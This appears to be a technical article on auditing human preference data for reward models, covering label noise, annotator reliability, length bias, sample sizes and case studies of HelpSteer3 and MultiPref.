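| Training pairs | Win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 77.6% |
| Random 64 percent | 74.8% |
| 64 percent with the best scores from a public reward model | 82.7% |
| 64 percent in the middle range | 84.0% |
| The 36 percent left out | 64.3% |

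An ordinary reward-model filter achieved much of the improvement over full training. The paper's headline gain of 13.58 percent seems to be relative rather than in percentage points. For this model, the reported 11.42 percent corresponds to about 8.8 points averaged over four benchmarks. The pairs left out were less useful, but a model trained on them still beat the starting model in 64 percent of comparisons. It would have been fairer to compare them with a random 36 percent of the data.

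The researchers argue that a pair's value depends on the model, because the method selected different pairs for different models, with more overlap within a model family than between families. This is plausible, and dataset E is an extreme example. But the overlap alone is weak evidence, since two noisy estimates of one fixed quality would also select different pairs.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reach a different conclusion about the highest-scoring pairs. Starting from the Bradley-Terry model, they argue for keeping pairs with a large and consistent reward difference, and report better reward models from data filtered this way. The studies mostly agree that the lowest-scoring pairs help least. They disagree about whether the highest-scoring pairs are the best examples or merely the easiest, and the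 answer may depend on how much of the signal comes from shortcuts. Current evidence supports dropping the lowest-scoring pairs more strongly than dropping the highest-scoring ones.

### Weighting annotators

Huang and colleagues tested their reliability estimates on HelpSteer2 and on MultiPref, which has 227 annotators. When they trained Llama 3 8B on MultiPref with DPO, using the estimates raised its win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, from 43.7 to 46.6 percent. With Qwen 2.5 7B, the win rate fell from 78.2 to 77.1 percent. Gains were larger with SimPO, a relative of DPO that did badly on HelpSteer2 without the estimates.

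The method also filters the data. It classifies 29 percent of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12 percent under simple averaging, and drops them. For the pairs that remain, it measures how strongly the reliable annotators agree and gives contested pairs less weight:

weight = (tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1) / 2

H is the entropy of the reliability-weighted vote, and λ is a constant. With λ at 1, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split one gets 0.50, so the reduction is mild. Without the weights, the Arena-Hard score was still 45.4 percent, which suggests that most of the gain came from the new labels and the dropped ties. Removing the pairs on which annotators reported the least confidence gave nearly the same score, 45.2 percent.

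HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated everyone who gave the first judgment on a pair as one person, everyone who gave the second as another, and so on. A reliability estimate of 0.48 or 0.70 for such a group is weak evidence of how reliable any individual was. In MultiPref, some of the lowest estimates were for people who had labeled very few pairs.

Assuming that each pair has one true label causes more trouble where tastes differ. Suppose 60 percent of annotators always prefer detailed answers and 40 percent always prefer short ones. The method will probably treat the majority's taste as the truth and estimate the minority's accuracy at zero. It then counts every minority vote for a short answer as evidence that the detailed one is better. Huang and colleagues describe the true label as a statistical summary rather than the only correct answer, but the model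 still trains on that summary.

### How to check a filter

The test pairs should not be cleaned. In dataset A, dropping negative pairs from the test set as well would raise a model's accuracy from 80 to 100 percent without changing the model. In real data, Song and colleagues found that correcting the test labels raised the accuracy of the model trained on uncleaned data by 0.73 points, more than cleaning the training data had raised accuracy on the original test set.

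A test set is also no longer independent once its results guide the filter. *When Data is the Algorithm* first combined five datasets and kept pairs that had good prompts and that the public reward model rated favorably. Llama's results improved slightly overall but fell on coding, mathematics and instruction following. The filter had cut the share of information-seeking prompts from 49 percent in the best original dataset to 29 percent. The researchers added 20,000 pairs to make up for this, and the final mixture beat the best original dataset by 2.1 points on average, with 30 percent fewer pairs. Since they chose the additions after seeing the benchmark scores, new benchmarks would give a better estimate of the gain.

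Comparing a filter with random removal of the same number of pairs shows whether the choice of pairs matters or only their number. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) used 100 validation pairs to score about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, removed different shares, retrained from the same starting point, and tested on 1,000 pairs not used in the scoring. Removing the worst 10 percent by influence raised accuracy by 1.5 points over the full dataset, a gain the paper reports as not statistically significant. It also did better than random removal, while the simple product of gradients did no better than random at finding harmful pairs. If a filter changes the mix of topics, the random control should match the new mix, or the comparison will not separate the effect of better labels from that of different prompts.

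A person should also read a sample of the flagged pairs, mixed with random ones, without seeing the recorded labels. Min and colleagues had people check the 100 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data with the most harmful influence scores. The reviewers judged 47 mislabeled, 38 correct and 15 tied, compared with 13 mislabeled in a random 100. The score was useful, but dropping all 100 flagged pairs would have discarded 38 good labels. AI checkers need the same caution as AI judges. On the test pairs that Song and colleagues flagged, Gemini confirmed 191 errors, but Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 all agreed on only 38.

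Finally, the developer should count how many labels the filter removes from each annotator. In dataset A, it should remove about 10 labels, give or take 6, from an annotator who gave 50. If a fifth of the annotators hold a consistent minority view instead, the filter removes all of their labels and none of anyone else's. The developer should also report accuracy on each group's own test labels before and after filtering, because overall accuracy can rise while accuracy for a smaller group falls. Where annotator IDs are missing, language, topic or data source can roughly substitute for them.

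Relabeling pairs is often better than deleting them. Three new judgments on each of the 8,500 pairs flagged in HH-RLHF would cost about $25,500, at a dollar per judgment. But replacing only the flagged labels still biases the data. In dataset A, it would raise the share of labels favoring the better response from 80 to 96 percent, because it redoes the mistaken labels on flagged pairs but not the labels elsewhere that were right by luck. If the developer adds the new labels and keeps the old ones, the share stays at 80 percent.

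## A complete audit, worked through

Suppose a team plans to collect 10,000 preference pairs from 50 annotators, with one label per pair at a dollar each. The audit has to begin before the first label because some information can't be recovered unless the team records it during collection. Most checks can run on a first batch of 2,500 pairs, while the team can still change the instructions or cancel the rest of the order.

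### What to build into collection

For every label, the team should store the two responses in the order the annotator saw them, an anonymous annotator number, the date, and the names of the models that wrote the responses. Software should randomize the order of the responses and which annotators get which prompts. The team should keep the raw labels even if it later filters or averages them.

Missing records limit what anyone can learn later. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried to compare groups of annotators in four public datasets but could do so in only two. In PRISM, no two people had judged the same item, and HelpSteer2 provided combined scores without annotator IDs.

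From the first batch, the team picks 400 pairs at random and buys three extra labels for each:

1. A second annotator from the same pool judges the pair.
2. The first annotator judges it again some days later, with the responses swapped in half the cases.
3. A trusted panel judges it, such as specialists or the people who wrote the instructions.

This adds 1,200 labels, or 12 percent of the order, although the panel's labels will probably cost more than a dollar each.

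If an AI judge supplies the labels, it should judge every pair in both orders. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (Lyu and Rahmani, 2026) cites a study in which two deployed judges had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but severe position bias. When Jha swapped the order of the responses, three open models reversed their preferences on 24 to 45 percent of pairs.

### What to run on the first batch

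1. Remove duplicate pairs, then count how often the first response won and how often the longer one did.
2. On the 400 pairs, compute agreement, kappa, test-retest agreement and agreement with the panel.
3. Split the batch into five parts by prompt. Train a small reward model on four parts, score the fifth, and repeat until every pair has a score from a model that never saw it. Do the same with length as the only input.
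4. If the model learns nothing, relabel the pairs so that the longer response always wins and train again. A second failure points to a bug.

Step 3 trains on 2,000 pairs five times, which takes about as much compute as one pass through 10,000 pairs. A score near zero is inconclusive, because 2,000 pairs may be too few for the model to start learning. A kappa near zero is more serious, because kappa doesn't depend on training. The team should find the cause before ordering more labels.

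### What to run before the main training

Once all 10,000 pairs are collected, the team sets aside 2,000 for testing, splitting by prompt so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets. It then trains on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and all 8,000 of the remaining pairs, and does three more runs on shuffled labels as a baseline. The team also measures how much the text improves predictions beyond what length alone can predict, and searches for predictive features that nobody suspected. If the team filters the data, it does so after these checks and leaves the test pairs unchanged.

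### How large the samples need to be

The margin of error on an agreement of 0.68 from 400 pairs is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 400) = 0.046

When both labels are equally common, kappa is 2 × agreement − 1, so its margin is twice that of agreement, about 0.09. In dataset A, the scores of single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8 bits, so the margin for usable information with 2,000 held-out pairs is 1.96 × 0.8 / √2,000 = 0.035 bits.

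| Measurement | Sample | 95 percent margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa of 0.36 | 400 doubly labeled pairs | 0.09 |
| Test-retest agreement of 0.68 | 400 repeats | 0.046 |
| Drop in test-retest agreement when the order changes | 200 repeats in each order | 0.09 |
| Share of pairs won by the longer response | 2,500 pairs | 0.02 |
| Usable information in dataset A | 2,000 held-out pairs | 0.035 bits |

These margins assume independent pairs. If the 400 pairs came from 40 prompts or five annotators, the real margins would be wider.

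The uncertainty in kappa carries over to the ceiling. A kappa of exactly 0.36 puts the ceiling between 0.28 and 0.36 bits per label. If kappa could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.45, the range widens to 0.20 to 0.45 bits. That range is narrow enough to show that a model extracting 0.07 bits is missing most of the signal, but too wide to show whether a model at 0.25 bits has room to improve. With 1,600 doubly labeled pairs, the range would narrow to 0.24 to 0.41 bits.

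### More labels per pair or more pairs

With 10,000 labels to spend, the team could label 10,000 pairs once or about 3,300 pairs three times. In dataset A, one label favors the better response 80 percent of the time and the majority of three does so 89.6 percent of the time. This is how much three labels reveal about which responses are better:

| Use of three labels in dataset A | Bits in total |
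|---|---|
| One pair, majority vote only | 0.52 |
| One pair, all three votes kept | 0.59 |
| Three pairs, one label each | 0.83 |

Labeling three pairs once each gives 1.6 times as much information as a majority vote of three labels on one pair, and it also exposes the model to more prompts. But this comparison leaves out the cost of making a pair. If a new pair costs c dollars before anyone labels it, three labels on one pair cost 3 + c dollars and three singly labeled pairs cost 3 + 3c. Labeling one pair three times gives more bits per dollar once c exceeds about $1.30 if the team keeps only the majority vote, or about 76 cents if it keeps all three votes. Prompts taken from chat logs cost almost nothing, so single labels are much the better choice for them. For a medical case that a doctor has to write, the team should buy several labels.

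The bits also measure only how well the labels identify whatever the annotators responded to. In dataset C, extra labels of either kind would just make the preference for length clearer. The team also could not measure agreement if every pair had only one label, so it plans to buy second labels for 400 pairs, even though single labels are more efficient for training.

If a dataset already has several votes per pair, training on the vote shares may work better than training on the majority vote. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on two benchmarks, using a three-billion-parameter model.

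| Training data | Benchmark | Vote shares | Majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% |

Vote shares did better in three of the four comparisons, but did worse in the one with the largest gap. Both versions used the same pairs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the money for extra votes would have been better spent on new pairs.

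### All the checks side by side

The panel in this table always recognizes the better response.

| Check | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Kappa | 0.36 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 | 1 |
| Reliability of three labels averaged | 0.63 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 | 1 |
| Test-retest agreement | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
| Small model's accuracy (50% with shuffled labels) | 80% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
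| Small model's usable information, in bits | 0.278 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with the annotator's identity | 0.278 | 0 | 0.531 | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with a larger model instead | 0.278 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | up to 1 |
| Information in length alone | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| What the text adds once length is known, small model | 0.278 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement with the trusted panel | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

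**High agreement with low information (E).** The annotators' judgments depend on something the model doesn't capture, so more labels won't help. After ruling out a bug, the team should try a model close in size to the final one, then give the model any information that only the annotators had, such as the result of running the code.

**Low agreement with high test-retest agreement (D).** Annotators have firm preferences that conflict. The 400 doubly labeled pairs are too few to show which annotators agree with each other, because 50 annotators form 1,225 possible pairings and most will have no labeled pair in common. The team can instead have all 50 judge the same 20 pairs, for 1,000 labels. In dataset D, any two annotators would then agree on all 20 or on none. The team must then decide whether to serve one group, train a model that receives information about who is asking, or write instructions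 that specify which preference annotators should apply.

**Low agreement and low test-retest agreement (B).** The team should stop buying labels and read some of the pairs. The responses may be too similar, the prompts may give annotators no reason to prefer either one, or the annotators may be rushing. Testing a revised task takes only another few hundred labels.

C's scores are high because of length, but only the last three rows show this. Two of those checks require someone to suspect length first. The comparison with the panel reveals a problem even if nobody does. The panel agrees with the annotators no more often than chance, although the annotators agree with each other 82 percent of the time. The team should rewrite the instructions and collect new labels on pairs whose responses have similar lengths, or in which the panel preferred the shorter one.

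In dataset A, every check gives a middling result and the model is close to the ceiling. The team can order the remaining pairs.

### HelpSteer3

HelpSteer3-Preference is a useful test of this sequence because it is public and has several votes per pair. According to the dataset card for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer 3*, each of the 40,476 pairs has up to three individual scores, with a short reason for each. The card doesn't mention annotator numbers in its description of the records.

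The first step is to remove duplicates. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports 24,768 prompts after removing duplicate records, with 1.03 records per prompt in a random tenth of them. That implies about 25,600 distinct records, so more than a third of the rows in the release appear to be copies. They are unlikely to be independent judgments of the same pair, because repeated judgments would often differ in strength, and the paper found such differences for only 11 prompts in the training data. A random split of the rows would therefore put copies of many records on both sides of the split.

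#### The held-out-annotator audit

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong preferences are more reproducible than weak ones. They withheld one vote at a time, kept the case only if the remaining votes agreed on a response, and then checked whether the withheld vote favored it too. A strength of 1 means "slightly better" and 3 means "much better".

| Average strength of the remaining votes | Withheld votes | Agreed on the winner |
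|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

They conclude that stronger preferences predict more reproducible choices. They caution that the 100 percent figures hold only where the remaining annotators agree, but NVIDIA's filter is a bigger problem. Wang and colleagues dropped every pair whose three closest votes differed by more than 2 on a scale from −3 to 3 with no zero. Two votes for different responses can pass this filter only if one is −1 and the other is +1. A vote of +2 or +3 therefore can't appear with a vote for the other response, so agreement in the lower two rows had to be 100 percent regardless of the annotators.

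The counts also give the overall agreement. A unanimous pair contributes three withheld votes to the audit, and a pair that splits two to one contributes only one. The 2,467 pairs contributed 7,165 votes, so 118 pairs split. Two randomly chosen votes on the same pair therefore favor the same response 96.8 percent of the time.

The 96.8 percent figure is far above the 60 to 77 percent that other projects report, but random voting would come close to it. If three annotators each picked one of the six grades at random, 28 percent of pairs would pass the filter. Within those pairs, two votes would favor the same response 93.3 percent of the time. NVIDIA's annotators were surely not guessing, but we can't tell how reliable they were from either the 96.8 percent or the published weighted kappa of 0.890.

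The filter also affects the comparison by Fang and colleagues. If about 95 percent of pairs are unanimous, vote shares and majority labels are nearly the same for HelpSteer3, so most of the 1.7-point difference on RewardBench probably comes from variation between training runs.

Quality control before release can raise agreement too. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier NVIDIA dataset, reports that weighted kappa for the helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after the vendor had at least two people review each annotation.

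#### Length and style

Under the guidelines, length should usually not directly influence annotators' choices, but they should slightly prefer the shorter response in a tie. The preferred responses were still longer on average in all four parts of the dataset. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on each part and tested it on RM-Bench, which includes pairs where length and formatting favor the right answer and pairs where they favor the wrong one.

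| Part of the dataset | Preferred responses longer by | Accuracy when style favors the right answer | Accuracy when style favors the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |

The model trained on code did little better than chance when style favored the wrong answer. This looks like the pattern in dataset C, except that the guidelines for code asked annotators to reward helpful comments. Comments make a response longer, so part of the preference for longer responses was intended. Comparing only four parts, with different prompts and annotators, can't prove that the length gap caused the differences in accuracy, but the effect is large enough to take seriously.

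The effect grew further when the team tuned a language model. With a reward model trained on the General, STEM and Code parts, the tuned model's answers became about 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as before. With the multilingual reward model, they stayed within 5 percent of their original length. So a gap of 10 or 20 percent in the labels can become very large after training.

### MultiPref as a contrast

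MultiPref has fewer pairs but more detailed annotation records. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), it contains 10,461 pairs over 5,323 prompts, and each pair has two labels from people with a relevant graduate degree and two from ordinary crowdworkers. The release identifies all 227 annotators, so *RE-PO* (2025) could estimate how reliable each one was. It found that a majority were reliable, and its method gave less weight to labels from a sizable minority.

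Even so, there are too few labels to estimate how often each annotator agrees with each of the others. If the work were spread evenly, any two annotators would have labeled only about 2.4 of the same pairs.

Jha found that the two experts on a pair gave different labels 50.1 percent of the time, and that experts and crowdworkers often reached different verdicts. On the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally, the two groups chose opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time. Jha takes this as evidence that the choice of annotators matters, but four people from a single pool could produce the same result. When four annotators in dataset A are split arbitrarily into two groups of two, and each group agrees internally, the groups choose opposite winners 11 percent of the time. A fair test would regroup MultiPref's annotators so that each group has one expert and one crowdworker, to see whether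 opposite verdicts become less common.

| Check | HelpSteer3-Preference | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between single annotators | Only after filtering: 96.8% on the winner, weighted kappa 0.890 | 49.9% between experts |
| Test-retest agreement | Cannot be computed | Cannot be computed |
| Reliability of each annotator | Cannot be computed | Can be estimated |
| Comparison of two groups on the same pairs | Cannot be computed | Possible, with mixed pairs as the baseline |
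| Usable information | Requires a training run | Requires a training run |
| Length | Preferred responses 3.6 to 19.4% longer | Can be counted from the file |
| Cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | Cannot be tested, since only one prompt has the necessary comparisons | Requires a count of comparisons per prompt |

A developer who wants to use HelpSteer3 should remove the copies, measure how much better the text predicts preferences than length alone in each part of the dataset, and pay for new labels on a few hundred random pairs. For MultiPref, the most useful next step is to test whether adding the annotator's identity improves predictions.

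### A dataset with one label per pair

Many older datasets have a single label for each pair, no annotator numbers and no repeats. The counts and training runs still work. A model's accuracy on held-out pairs even gives a minimum for the agreement that nobody measured:

kappa ≥ (2 × accuracy − 1)²

This reverses the earlier formula for the ceiling and rests on the same assumptions. If a model reaches 80 percent accuracy, kappa must be at least 0.36, which matches dataset A's kappa exactly. In *Data Checklist*, Mistral-7B matched 72.74 percent of the labels in Anthropic's harmlessness data, so two annotators would agree on at least 60 percent of pairs. Low accuracy doesn't show that agreement is low, because the model may be too weak. A leak between training and test pairs would make the minimum too high.

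To learn more, the developer has to buy labels. Having two new annotators label each of 400 random pairs would cost about $800. The annotators should see the original instructions, if those still exist, but not the old labels. Suppose they agree with each other on 82 percent of pairs and with the old labels on 74 percent. If each pair has one better response and each group makes mistakes at a constant rate, the new annotators are right 90 percent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The old labels must then be right 80 percent of the time, since 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

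If the new annotators agree well with each other but match the old labels only half the time, the two groups were probably judging different things. The developer should then check whether length or another suspected factor explains the mismatch before deciding which group to trust. If the new annotators don't agree with each other, the pairs may be the problem. Having each annotator label a few pairs twice will show whether their own judgments are consistent.

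If the labels came from an AI judge, the developer can rerun it, provided the exact model, prompt and output format are still available. Jha kept the model and prompt the same but asked for a bare grade instead of a structured record, and the judge gave the same grade on only 47.2 percent of 500 pairs. Between the two runs, 146 preferences moved from the first response to the second, and only 3 moved the other way. A developer who guessed the format wrong could mistake these differences for noise in the original labels.
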